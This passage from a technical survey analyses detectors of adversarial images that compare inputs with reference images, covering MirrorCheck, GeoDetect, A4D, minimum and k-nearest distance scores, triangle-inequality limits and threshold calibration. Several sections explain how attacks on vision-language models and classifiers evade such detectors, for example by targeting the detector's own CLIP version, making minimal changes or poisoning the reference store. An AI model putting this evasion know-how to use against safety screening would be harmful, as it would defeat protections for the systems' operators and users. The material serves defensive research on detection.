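If the detector makes its reference from the input, the box appears in both. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, built such a detector for online shops that use product photographs to decide which items to recommend. An attacker can alter the photographs to change the ranking. The detector runs before the recommender system:

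1. A denoising network produces a cleaned copy of the input.
2. A second network computes an embedding of the input and one of the cleaned copy.
3. The detector flags the input if the L2 distance between the embeddings is above 0.2.

There is only one reference, so the detector does not need to find a minimum distance, and the reference is always aligned with the input. The distance also differs from a general perceptual distance because Yin and colleagues trained the second network to give clean and denoised images similar embeddings and to push the embeddings of adversarial images away from both.

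The detector was tested on photographs from two sets of Amazon products, with about half of the images adversarial and attack strengths of 8, 16, 32 and 64. On the Amazon Fashion set, it classified between 95.2% and 96.7% of images correctly. On Amazon Men, it reached 88.3% at strength 8 and between 94.1% and 96.6% at the higher strengths. Because about half of the images were adversarial, 88.3% accuracy means that the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks average about 11.7%.

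The second network was trained only on FGSM attacks of strength 16. The results show that it also works at other strengths, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. The denoising network performed poorly against PGD even though its training included PGD attacks. On Amazon Men, Yin and colleagues measured how often the recommender ranked a product the customer had really chosen in the top ten of a list of 101. It did so for 42.6% of customers with clean images and 2.9% under FGSM, and denoising raised the second figure to 41.0%. PGD reduced it to zero, and denoising alone raised it to only 8.9%.

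The cleaned copy of a PGD image evidently still contains much of the attack. Anything the denoiser leaves in place adds nothing to the distance between the input and its cleaned copy, which makes the attack harder to detect. The opposite error can occur if the denoiser smooths away real detail, such as the weave of a fabric, and leaves a clean photograph far from its own reference. MagNet, which compares an input with its reconstruction, has the same two weaknesses.

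### Generating a reference from a caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) makes a reference that shares the input's meaning but not its pixels. It is designed for vision-language models, which answer in text. The protected model writes a caption for the input, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, generates a new picture from the caption. The detector flags the input if the CLIP embeddings of the two images are too dissimilar. In one example, the model BLIP described a clean photograph as a leopard lying on a rock, and the generated picture had a similarity of 0.87 to the input. For an adversarial image, BLIP's caption described a man jumping over a fence on a horse, and the similarity was 0.57.

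Fares and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 images per setting, with attacks limited to 8/255. They averaged the similarities from five versions of CLIP. The detector detected between 78% and 91% of adversarial images, with false positive rates between 9% and 22%, depending on the model and the attack. Detection is hard partly because a caption leaves out most of a picture, so even clean inputs can differ a lot from their references. With BLIP and one version of CLIP, similarities for clean images averaged 0.70 but went as low as 0.16.

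MirrorCheck failed when it relied on the version of CLIP that the attacker had used. In one attack, the attacker chooses a caption, generates a picture from it, and alters the input until its embedding is close to the picture's. If the attack succeeds, MirrorCheck generates its reference from much the same caption, so the embeddings of the input and the reference are already close. Against the model UniDiffuser, Fares and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 for adversarial images and 0.75 for clean ones. The detection rate was 37% and the false positive rate 64%, which is worse than guessing. Averaging over all five versions of CLIP raised the detection rate to 87% and lowered the false positive rate to 13%.

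MirrorCheck can't run before inference, because it needs the protected model's caption. An operator could use a separate captioning model instead, but MirrorCheck detects an attack only if the caption is wrong. If the attack fools only the protected model, the separate model will describe the image correctly. The generated picture will then resemble the input, and the detector will miss the attack.

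## Taking the minimum distance, and how far an attack can move it

A detector with many references measures an input's distance to each one and has to reduce those distances to one score. The minimum-distance detector keeps only the smallest, because a clean image needs to resemble just one reference. On the belt, a clean gear looks nothing like the bracket or the valve, so its distances of 0.41 and 0.46 to them don't indicate an attack.

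### The mean and the k-th nearest distance

The mean of all the distances includes the irrelevant ones. The attack raises the gear's mean distance from 0.32 to 0.37, an increase of only 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the minimum. The mean also depends on which other reference images are in the store. If the operator adds 98 more photographs of valves, the clean gear's mean rises to about 0.46, while its minimum stays at 0.08.

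Worse, an image can get a low mean by being moderately close to every reference. Suppose a blurred grey picture lies at 0.30 from all three references. Its mean is lower than the clean gear's, although it shows no machine part. Its minimum is also 0.30, which is twice the threshold.

A compromise is the distance to the k-th nearest of the n references, where k = 1 gives the minimum. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used this score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* to recognise images unlike those a classifier had learned from, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 model. They considered k from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They were not trying to detect adversarial images, and their embeddings came from the classifier itself, so their detector can't check an image before the classifier runs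 on it.

A large k requires many references for every kind of clean image. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 50 close neighbours are easy to find. The belt detector has only one photograph of each part, so the clean gear's second-nearest reference shows a different part, at a distance of 0.41.

Another option is to average the k nearest distances. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, place both scores in one family:

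score = ( (1/k) × Σ dᵢ^q )^(1/q)

The sum runs over the k nearest distances. Setting q = 1 gives their average, and letting q grow without limit gives the k-th distance alone. The average had a higher AUROC than the k-th distance on all six datasets in one comparison, by 0.002 to 0.034, with between 30 and 4,970 measurements per example. On another 23 datasets, Gu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) treats the two scores as different weightings of the same neighbours and proposes giving more weight to the farther ones.

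Gu and colleagues looked for anomalies inside a mixed, unlabelled collection. A larger k helps there because two similar anomalies can be each other's nearest neighbour, which would give both a low minimum distance. In a store of trusted images, this happens only if the store contains an adversarial image. One such image is enough to make a minimum-distance detector miss similar attacks, whereas with k = 5 the attacker would need five. The minimum therefore suits a small store that the operator has checked carefully, and a larger k suits a big one that nobody has inspected image by image.

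An operator who changes k also needs a new threshold, because the k-th distance grows with k. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) includes a correction for k in its score.

### Adding references lowers the scores

Adding a reference can lower the minimum distance of any image, clean or adversarial, or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Suppose the operator of the belt adds a grainy photograph of the gear, and the altered gear image lies at 0.14 from it. The altered image's minimum distance falls from 0.19 to 0.14, below the threshold of 0.15, and the detector accepts it. After adding references, the operator has to set the threshold again using clean images.

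How much the extra references help depends on how strongly the distances to them are correlated. The detector flags an image only if its distance to every reference exceeds the threshold. Suppose each distance has a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold for a clean image and an 80% chance for an adversarial one, and that the distances are independent. Going from one reference to five then lowers the false positive rate from 30% to about 0.2% (0.3⁵), but it also lowers the detection rate from 80% to about 33% (0.8⁵).

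Lowering the threshold recovers the lost detections. If the distances follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that brings the false positive rate back to 30% gives a detection rate of about 92%. So five references separate the two groups better than one if the distances are independent.

Real distances are not independent, because they all involve the same input. A dark photograph is likely to be far from every reference taken in good light. Suppose one clean photograph in five comes from the night shift and exceeds the threshold against every reference, while each of the others has a 0.125 chance of exceeding it against any one reference. The overall chance for one reference is again 0.3. With five references, the false positive rate falls only to 20%. Adding a thousand more daytime references would not reduce it further, but adding a few from the night shift might.

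When clean images vary in many ways, adding more references only slowly reduces the distance to the nearest one. Gu and colleagues describe this variety with an intrinsic dimension b, roughly the number of independent ways in which clean examples differ. If the chance of finding a clean image within a distance r grows like r^b, halving the typical distance to the nearest reference takes 2^b times as many references. That is about 1,000 times as many for b = 10 and about a million times for b = 20.

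### Storage and search

The choice of distance largely determines how many references the operator can store. At the sizes Moayeri and Feizi give, a million references take about 8 gigabytes with SimCLR and 2 terabytes with AlexNet LPIPS. Each LPIPS comparison also involves about 244 times as many numbers as a SimCLR comparison.

Some distances fall between these extremes. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) built a perceptual distance of the same name from DINOv2, without human judgements. Its fast version keeps 64 numbers for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, or 16,384 numbers for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Unlike a single embedding, these numbers still record where in the picture each feature lies.

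The detector can compute the stored numbers in advance, so a new input needs only one pass through the network before the search. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a search library, and noted that modern approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. An approximate search may miss the nearest reference and return one farther away. This makes the score too high, which can cause a false alarm but can't let through an image that an exact search would have blocked.

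The detector doesn't always need the exact minimum. It can pass an image as soon as it finds one reference within the threshold, so only the images it blocks require a full search.

### The limit on how far the score can move

Let x be a clean image, x′ its altered copy and e the distance between them, measured with the detector's own d. Let r be the reference nearest to x. The triangle inequality states that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. It follows that

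s(x′) ≤ d(x′, r) ≤ d(x′, x) + d(x, r) = e + s(x)

The same argument with x and x′ swapped shows that the score can't fall by more than e. The same limit applies to the k-th nearest distance or an average of distances, because an attack of size e changes each distance by at most e.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses this property to protect a classifier that stores prototypes for each class and gives an image the label of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype of the right class is at a distance of 0.2 and the nearest of any other class is at 0.8, an attack must move the image by at least 0.3, half the difference, to change the label. Small attacks can move the distances only a little, which helps a classifier but is the main obstacle for a detector.

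To turn the limit into rates, let F(z) be the share of clean images with a score of at most z. The false positive rate at threshold τ is 1 − F(τ). The detector can flag an altered image only if its original already scored more than τ − e. If the attacker's originals are typical clean images and no attack is larger than e, then

detection rate ≤ 1 − F(τ − e)

The next table shows this calculation for two invented stores, both with normally distributed clean scores, a 5% false positive rate and attacks of size e = 0.03.

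| | Loosely matching references | Closely matching references |
|---|---|---|
| Mean clean score | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Threshold τ | 0.582 | 0.028 |
| τ − e | 0.552 | −0.002 |
| Highest possible detection rate | 15% | Almost 100% |

With loosely matching references, no threshold with that false positive rate can detect more than 15% of the attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the limit falls to about 4%. With closely matching references, the limit allows almost any detection rate.

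The mean score does not affect this difference. For normally distributed scores, the limit depends only on the false positive rate and on e divided by the standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rate can reach 50% only if e is at least 1.64 standard deviations, and 95% only if e is at least 3.29. Adding references therefore helps if it reduces the spread of the clean scores, not just their mean.

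The actual detection rate may be well below the limit. To raise the score by the full e, an attack has to move the image directly away from its nearest reference, and an attacker who only wants to fool the protected model has no reason to do that. A random change in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the direction of the reference. If the attack's change is at right angles too, then by Pythagoras the new score is √(s² + e²), provided the same reference stays nearest. With loosely matching references, a score of 0.50 rises by less than 0.001, and the detection rate is 5.2%, barely above the false positive rate. With closely matching references, a score of 0.02 rises to 0.036, and the detector catches every attack.

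### Distances that need converting

*Smoothing the Disentangled Latent Style Space for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) and *Smooth image-to-image translations with latent space interpolations* (2022) point out that LPIPS in its original form violates the triangle inequality. It does so because it adds up squared differences. If three images lie on a line in activation space, each 0.1 from the next, the squared distance between neighbors is 0.01 and the squared distance between the two end images is 0.04, which is twice the 0.02 total of going through the middle image.

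Taking the square root of the total solves the problem, because the result is an ordinary L2 distance between two long lists of activations. The root preserves the order of the distances, so the detector makes the same decisions if the operator also takes the root of the threshold. But the limit applies to the root, so an attack can raise the LPIPS score by more than the attack's own LPIPS distance. For example, an attack with an LPIPS distance of 0.01 has e = 0.1. If the original's LPIPS score is 0.25, its root is 0.5, and the attack can raise the root to 0.6, which corresponds to an LPIPS score of 0.36. The score can rise by 0.11, eleven times the attack's LPIPS distance.

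Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, needs a similar conversion. Saini and colleagues show that if both embeddings are scaled to length 1, it equals half the squared L2 distance between them. Doubling it and taking the square root gives a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), which uses cosine distance to the k-th nearest training image, would need this step. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) and Sun and colleagues already use the L2 distance between embeddings of length 1.

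Some distances rarely violate the triangle inequality. One is the full version of JLD, which adds a cosine term to an L2 distance. Saini and colleagues tested it on 171.4 million sets of three images and found at most 107 violations per million, the largest by 3.6%. Those images had ordinary distortions such as noise and compression, and an attacker could search for worse cases.

Hill's patch score can violate the inequality by a wide margin because it ignores the 14 or so largest patch distances. An attack that changes only ten patches therefore has e = 0. But if the original already differed from its reference in ten other patches, the altered copy differs in 20, and the score can jump from zero to a high value. Aligning the input separately with each reference can also invalidate the limit because, as Saini and colleagues note for cropping, the proof requires each image to have the same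 representation in every comparison.

### When attacks are large or the references change

A standard attack can move an image a long way in LPIPS. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports an average distance of 1.13 for four types of attack on CIFAR-10, using AlexNet and the square root. The largest possible value in that version is √10, or about 3.16. Voráček and Hein proved that, for 40.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, no change within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 could make their classifier wrong. An L∞ attack of 8/255 still reduced its accuracy to zero, so it must have moved at least those images by more than 0.5. Unless the clean scores also vary enormously, the limit is useless against attacks that move images this far. Such large moves still don't guarantee detection, since the altered image may end up close to another reference.

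Visible patches can be large too. One that adds 0.03 to the LPIPS total, as much as the cardboard box in the loading bay, has e = 0.17 after taking the square root. With the loosely matching references in the table, a patch this large would raise the highest possible detection rate from 15% to about 97%. If only some attacks are large, the limit rises by at most their share of all attacks, so if one attack in ten exceeds 0.03, the limit rises from 15% to no more than 25%.

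A distance that reacts strongly to faint noise may increase e, but this helps only if the clean scores don't spread out as well. If both e and the standard deviation become ten times as large, the limit stays at 15%. A distance can also be insensitive to most changes. Saini and colleagues calculate that very small changes along at least 89% of the independent directions in pixel space have no effect on the patch-based part of JLD.

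Some networks limit e by design. *LipSim* (2023) proves that with a suitably constrained network, a pixel change of a given L2 size alters the cosine distance to any fixed image by at most that size. This bound applies directly to cosine distance, so it doesn't need the conversion. For the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the score can move by at most 0.5. An 8/255 attack on a 224 by 224 pixel image can reach an L2 size of 12, but cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the guarantee adds no limit in that case.

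The formula for the detection rate also assumes that attackers start from typical clean images. An attacker who can choose the original will prefer one with a low score, and if that score is at most τ − e, detection is impossible. Conversely, an experiment can overstate the detection rate if its adversarial images come from a different collection than the references. Their originals may already score above the threshold because they differ from the references, so the detector would flag them even without an attack.

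Finally, the references must stay the same when the input changes. Detectors that make a reference from the input, such as MirrorCheck, don't meet this condition. If g(x) is the reference made from x, the score can change by up to e plus the distance between g(x) and g(x′). An attack that makes the caption wrong barely changes the input but produces an entirely different reference. The score can then rise by far more than e, whereas with a fixed store of clean images it can rise by at most e.

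## References drawn from other clean images

Most operators don't have a clean original of each incoming image. For example, users of a photo-sharing site upload pictures the operator has never seen. The references then have to be other clean images, such as the protected model's training images, and the detector works only if clean inputs are closer to those references than altered inputs are.

There is no published test of minimum LPIPS distance to such a store, but some related measurements are useful. *Cross-Domain Cascaded Deep Feature Translation* (2019), which presents a method for turning pictures of zebras into pictures of giraffes, reports a search of a whole giraffe collection for the closest matches to a zebra by LPIPS. Even the closest giraffes differed from the zebra in scale, position and content. Attacks produce much smaller differences. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered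 images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average LPIPS distance between an altered image and its original is 0.09 for a perturbation budget of 8/255, 0.24 for 16/255 and 0.40 for 32/255.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many attacks a threshold would catch. LPIPS is a squared distance, so by Pythagoras an attack at right angles to the direction of the nearest reference adds its own LPIPS distance to the score. An average 8/255 attack would raise the score of a photograph at 0.50 from its nearest reference to 0.59. A threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 56% of such attacks if clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 23% if the standard deviation is 0.10. The actual standard deviation for a store of varied photographs is unknown.

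### GeoDetect

The closest published tests use embeddings instead of LPIPS. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs with randomly chosen clean images to protect vision-language models, which match images with text. Among these models, CLIP produces separate image and text embeddings, and ALBEF and TCL also combine them into a fused embedding.

GeoDetect takes its embeddings from the protected model itself. For each input it draws a random batch of clean references, 128 for CLIP and 64 for ALBEF and TCL. The researchers tried four scores:

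- The k-nearest-neighbour score is the average L2 distance from the input to the 10 closest references in the batch.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input lies from the mean of the clean embeddings, relative to how much clean images vary in each direction. A deviation of 0.1 counts as 0.2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, but as 10 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01.
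- The density score averages the input's similarity to the references, using a similarity that falls quickly with distance. A low density suggests an attack.
- The local intrinsic dimension (LID) depends on how the distances to the k nearest references compare with the largest of them, rₖ. The formula is −k / Σ log(rⱼ / rₖ).

Two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 give an LID of 2.9, while two at distances 9 and 10 give 19. An image far from all the references tends to have neighbours at similar distances, so its LID is high. GeoDetect computes the LID at several layers of the model and combines the values with a rule trained on clean and altered images. The other three scores need only a threshold. Of the four, the k-nearest-neighbour score is the most similar to a minimum distance.

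The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255 in ten steps. One version targeted the image embedding and another targeted the fused embedding. A third, Co-Attack, altered the image and one token of the text together. The AUROC depended heavily on the target:

| Model, target of the attack and images | k-nearest-neighbour | Mahalanobis | Density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image embedding, ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
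| ALBEF, image embedding, ImageNet | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.919 |
| ALBEF, fused embedding, ImageNet | 0.519 | 0.814 | 0.668 | 0.788 |
| ALBEF, fused embedding, STL-10 | 0.760 | 0.993 | 0.886 | 0.966 |
| ALBEF, fused embedding, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

The CLIP result is striking because it used so few references. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random batch of 128 images has about a 12% chance of containing one from the input's class. Even so, a threshold that caught 95% of the attacks flagged only 1.6% of clean images. Since an attack can't raise the score by more than the distance it moves the image's embedding, these attacks must have moved the embeddings a long way compared with the spread of the clean scores.

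They could do so because the attack targeted the same embedding that the detector measured. When the attack on ALBEF targeted the fused embedding instead, the k-nearest-neighbour score was barely better than chance on ImageNet, and catching 95% of attacks meant flagging 93.6% of clean images. With TCL, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.33 and 0.34 on two collections of captioned photographs, so the altered images tended to be closer to the references than the clean ones were.

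### Why altered images might leave the clean region

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attribute the high scores to the way clean embeddings are distributed. In vision-language models, clean embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the others, and this imbalance is greater than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They model an attack as a change that makes the embedding as improbable as possible among clean ones. In their solution, the attack multiplies the embedding's component in a direction with variance σ by λ / (σ + λ), where λ is a constant. If λ is 1, a component with a variance of 9 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 99% of its size. The directions in which clean embeddings vary little therefore make up a larger share of the altered embedding.

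Measurements on CLIP support this. Altered images had more of their embedding in the rarely used directions, and the clean images' ten main directions reproduced their embeddings less accurately. The researchers describe this as leaving the manifold, the curved surface near which clean embeddings lie.

They then state a theorem that if clean embeddings lie within a distance α of the manifold and an altered one lies more than 3α from it, the altered one has a greater expected distance to a random clean embedding than its original has. These conditions don't seem to be enough to guarantee that. Suppose the clean embeddings lie evenly along a line from 0 to 100. An embedding at one end has an average distance of 50 to the others. If an attack moves it to the middle of the line and 1 unit to the side, it is off the line, but its average distance falls to about 25. TCL's low AUROC shows that an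 attack can also bring a real embedding closer to clean ones.

The minimum distance handles this example better if the references are dense enough. If they are 0.1 units apart, a clean image is at most 0.05 from the nearest one, so a score of about 1 stands out. A sideways move of 1 is hard to detect when the references are 10 units apart, because a clean image can then be up to 5 from the nearest one.

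GeoDetect needs the protected model's image encoder to process the input, so it can't run before inference. It can still block the image before the model produces a label or a search result. An operator could put a separate copy of CLIP in front of another model, but an attack on that model wouldn't be designed to push CLIP's embedding as far as possible. The figures for attacks on CLIP itself are therefore weak evidence that this arrangement would work.

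### A4D and attacks that make small changes

A⁴D is an example of CLIP screening images for a different model. It compares the input with ten sentences about noise and tampering. It then standardises the ten similarities using the mean and standard deviation from 200 clean images, and combines them with the weights that capture the most variation among those images. Krakover and colleagues also tested on altered images when choosing the sentences and the way of combining the similarities, so the design isn't completely independent of known attacks.

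They also tested a simpler distance score. CLIP embeddings shift further as an attack's budget grows. The score measures how close an input lies to the expected endpoint of that shift, where attacked images gather, rather than its distance from clean references. On small photographs from 200 classes, the score's AUROC was 0.94 for FGSM, 0.89 for PGD, 0.88 for AutoAttack and 0.85 for Square, but only 0.67 for DeepFool and 0.66 for Carlini-Wagner.

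If clean and altered scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC of 0.94 for FGSM means that the attack shifts the average score by about 2.2 standard deviations, while the AUROC of 0.66 for Carlini-Wagner means a shift of about 0.6. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would then catch about 70% of the FGSM images and 15% of the Carlini-Wagner images.

As with A⁴D's own results, both the shape and the size of the changes may contribute. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool change an image only as much as is needed to fool the classifier, so their images may move only a short way along the path. An attacker can choose to make small changes, which are a problem for any detector that relies on distance. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 in their main tests, so their near-perfect results don't show that GeoDetect would catch the smallest successful changes.

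Replacing the endpoint with sentences helps for some models. A⁴D's AUROC against Carlini-Wagner ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across four classifiers. A detector that estimates the amount of noise in the image did no better than chance against the same attack, although its AUROC against FGSM was at least 0.94 on all four.

### Earlier detectors based on training images

Researchers had compared inputs with training images for years before GeoDetect, usually using the protected model's output as well. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2018) accepted a classifier's label only if the nearest training images supported that class enough. This check needs the predicted label, so it can't run before inference.

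*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the classifier's embeddings without relying on the label it predicts. The detector finds the references nearest to the input, then the references nearest to those, and links them in a graph. A second network, trained on clean and altered images, uses the graph to classify the input as adversarial or not. The reference set for CIFAR-10 had 5,000 clean images and an altered copy of each. When the second network had trained on the attack being tested, the AUROC was 0.999 for FGSM, 0.91 for PGD and 0.90 for Carlini-Wagner.

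They also tested a simpler detector that uses only the nearest neighbours. Against attacks that ignored the detector, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.51 and 0.57 on ImageNet. It seems to rely at least partly on the neighbours' labels, so it is only indirect evidence about minimum distance. Still, the gap between it and GeoDetect is large, probably because a classifier groups its embeddings by class. An attack on the label only has to move an image from one group to another, where many clean references of the wrong class may be nearby.

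Training a detector on adversarial images can help, but what it learns may not transfer to other attacks. When Abusnaina and colleagues trained their detector on Carlini-Wagner images, its AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.63. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports better transfer for a detector trained on PGD and tested on four other attacks.

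A defence can also use an input's nearest neighbours to relabel it instead of flagging it. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) looked up the 50 images closest to the input in a database of up to 50 billion, and returned a weighted average of the predictions the classifier had already made for them. Against PGD attacks made with the same classifier, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 3.8% without the defence to 46.2% with a database of a billion selected images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 68.1%. The defence offered only limited protection when the attacker had the database.

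Dubey and colleagues started from much the same idea as GeoDetect, that attacks move images away from natural ones. But their method works because an altered image usually still has useful neighbours. Even when the final label was wrong, it was often similar to the right one, such as labrador instead of golden retriever. They didn't test whether the distance to those neighbours could reveal an attack. If an altered image of a golden retriever is close to images of other dogs, its minimum distance may be typical of a clean image.

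### Unfamiliar images and altered ones

Distance from clean references measures how unusual an image is, not whether somebody altered it. Suppose the belt from the earlier example starts to carry washers, and the operator hasn't yet added a reference photograph of one. A clean washer might score 0.40 while the altered gear still scores 0.19, because a washer differs from a gear far more than an altered gear does. Any threshold low enough to block the altered gear also blocks the washer, and raising it above 0.40 lets both through.

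Other researchers use nearly the same scores to find things other than adversarial images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) looks for anomalies by finding the nearest clean reference patch for each patch of an image and averaging the largest 1% of the distances. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) treats a large average distance to the five nearest of 1,000 real photographs as a sign that an image is AI-generated. Sun and colleagues used the distance to the k-th nearest training image to find pictures from outside a classifier's training data. An operator can't tell from a single high score whether an image was attacked, is anomalous, is AI-generated or comes from outside the training data.

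A clean image can also be unfamiliar because of its quality. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested a detector that measures how much the outputs of several deepfake detectors change when the image changes slightly. The detector almost always flagged real photographs saved as low-quality JPEGs. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a detector that compares a network's layers with one another had a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary clean images, 4.5% with added random noise of 8/255, and 17.5% with noise of 32/255. Neither detector measures distance to references, but a reference store that contains only sharp, lightly compressed pictures could cause similar errors.

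A detector can sometimes separate attacks from harmless novelty. *USAD* (2026) compares whole batches of images with clean reference sets. One of its statistics caught every batch attacked with PGD at 4/255, but it also flagged 7.77% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs similar to CIFAR-10. The AUROC between the two kinds of batch was 0.9996, so a higher threshold could avoid most of these false alarms. This is encouraging for an operator who expects only mild changes in the input. However, a batch averages out much of the variation between pictures, while a minimum-distance detector has to score each image alone. CIFAR-10.1 also has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, so it contains nothing as unfamiliar as the washer.

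### Coverage and class balance

A reference store covers an input if it contains a clean image close enough to that input. Random sampling covers common classes first. If a class makes up 1% of the images, a random batch of 128 has about a 28% chance of containing no images from that class. A detector that scores inputs by their minimum distance to the references may then block clean images of that class. A score that averages the distances to the 10 nearest references needs about ten good matches, so the detector can block a clean image even when the store contains one or two.

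The detector can wrongly flag clean images from rare classes even when the store contains those classes. If clean images vary in about ten independent ways, images from a class with a tenth as many references as a common class are about 1.26 times as far from their nearest reference. Suppose clean images from the common class have an average score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.233 to flag 5% of them. Clean images from the rare class would average about 0.25. With the same standard deviation, the detector would flag about 83% of them.

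Choosing the same number of references for every class reduces this problem but doesn't necessarily remove it, because some classes vary more than others. Photographs of one model of valve may all look alike, while photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background. The operator can instead measure the scores of clean images in each class separately and add references to the classes with the highest scores. This only works for classes the operator knows about.

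Dubey and colleagues found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time they doubled the database. A database of images with hashtags related to the ImageNet classes gave an accuracy 1 to 4 points higher than a database of random images of the same size. These figures concern relabelling, but relevant references are probably better for detection too, because irrelevant pictures take up storage without bringing clean inputs any closer to a reference. Krakover and colleagues assume that their 200 clean images represent the images the detector will later receive, and list this as a limitation.

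### Altered images among the references

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assume their clean data contain no adversarial images. That is reasonable for a standard research collection, but less so for references gathered from the web or users' uploads. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a random batch of 128 has a 12% chance of containing at least one, and a store of 10,000 almost certainly contains several.

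One altered reference is enough to make a minimum-distance detector miss similar attacks, but it would lower an average of the 10 nearest distances by only about a tenth. The altered reference might also hide attacks on other pictures. Krakover and colleagues found that attacked images gather in a particular region of CLIP's embedding space, so a reference in that region could lie close to many of them.

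Altered references can help if the detector can distinguish them from clean ones. Abusnaina and colleagues compared clean reference sets with sets that also contained attacked copies. For PGD on CIFAR-10, adding the copies raised their detector's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91, and raised the AUROC of a version with a simpler graph from 0.54 to 0.86. Their network had trained on clean and attacked examples, so it could learn to treat closeness to attacked images as a sign of an attack. A minimum-distance detector treats every reference as clean, so the same copies would make similar attacks appear closer to clean images.

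## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The threshold determines how many clean images the detector blocks by mistake. Operators rarely know which attacks to expect, but they can usually collect clean images, so a common rule uses only those. The operator scores a calibration set (clean images kept separate from the references), chooses a target false positive rate, and sets the threshold so that this share of the calibration scores lies above it. For a 2% target, the threshold is the 98% quantile of those scores.

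*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies this rule to SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations with a few active features out of many thousands. Its score is the number of active features among 256 related to attacks, averaged over the parts of the image. The researchers needed adversarial images to select those features but set the threshold with 100 clean images and a 2% target. SAEgis can't run before inference because it uses the protected model's activations, but the threshold rule works for any score, including a minimum distance.

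If the threshold is the 98th smallest score from only 100 images, the false positive rate averages 3/101, or about 3%. This is slightly above the 2% maximum that the paper claims for the rule.

### The finite-sample rule

To set the threshold from n calibration images and a target false alarm rate α, the operator calculates (n + 1)(1 − α), rounds up to a whole number k, and uses the k-th smallest score. With 199 images and a 5% target, 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

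This works because, if a new clean image comes from the same source as the 199 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked together. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the ten highest places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. The scores don't need to follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution.

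*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) expresses the same idea as a p-value. The detector counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new image's score, adds 1, and divides by n + 1. It flags the image if the result is at most α. The p-value is always at least 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration images. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which detects hidden signals in generated text, uses the largest of 512 calibration scores as its threshold. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1/513, or about 0.2%, but according to the paper, this holds only for the setting it evaluated.

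The guarantee assumes that a new clean input follows the same distribution as the calibration data, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) states. For example, calibrating on daytime photographs gives no guarantee for photographs taken at night.

### How far one threshold can miss its target

The 5% false positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have collected, so the true rate for the one they have may be higher or lower. With 199 images, it lies between about 2.8% and 7.8% for nine out of ten calibration sets. With 1,999 images, the range narrows to between 4.2% and 5.8%.

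*RPP* (2026), a detector of poisoned training images, has a theorem that limits the false positive rate to α + 1/(n + 1) for any given calibration set of n images. For 200 images and a 5% target, the limit would be 5.5%. Such a limit can hold only on average across calibration sets. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) calibrated a watermark detector to a 5% target on 20 random splits of its data, each with 200 calibration examples and 800 held-out examples. The false positive rate on the held-out examples ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points with groups of this size.

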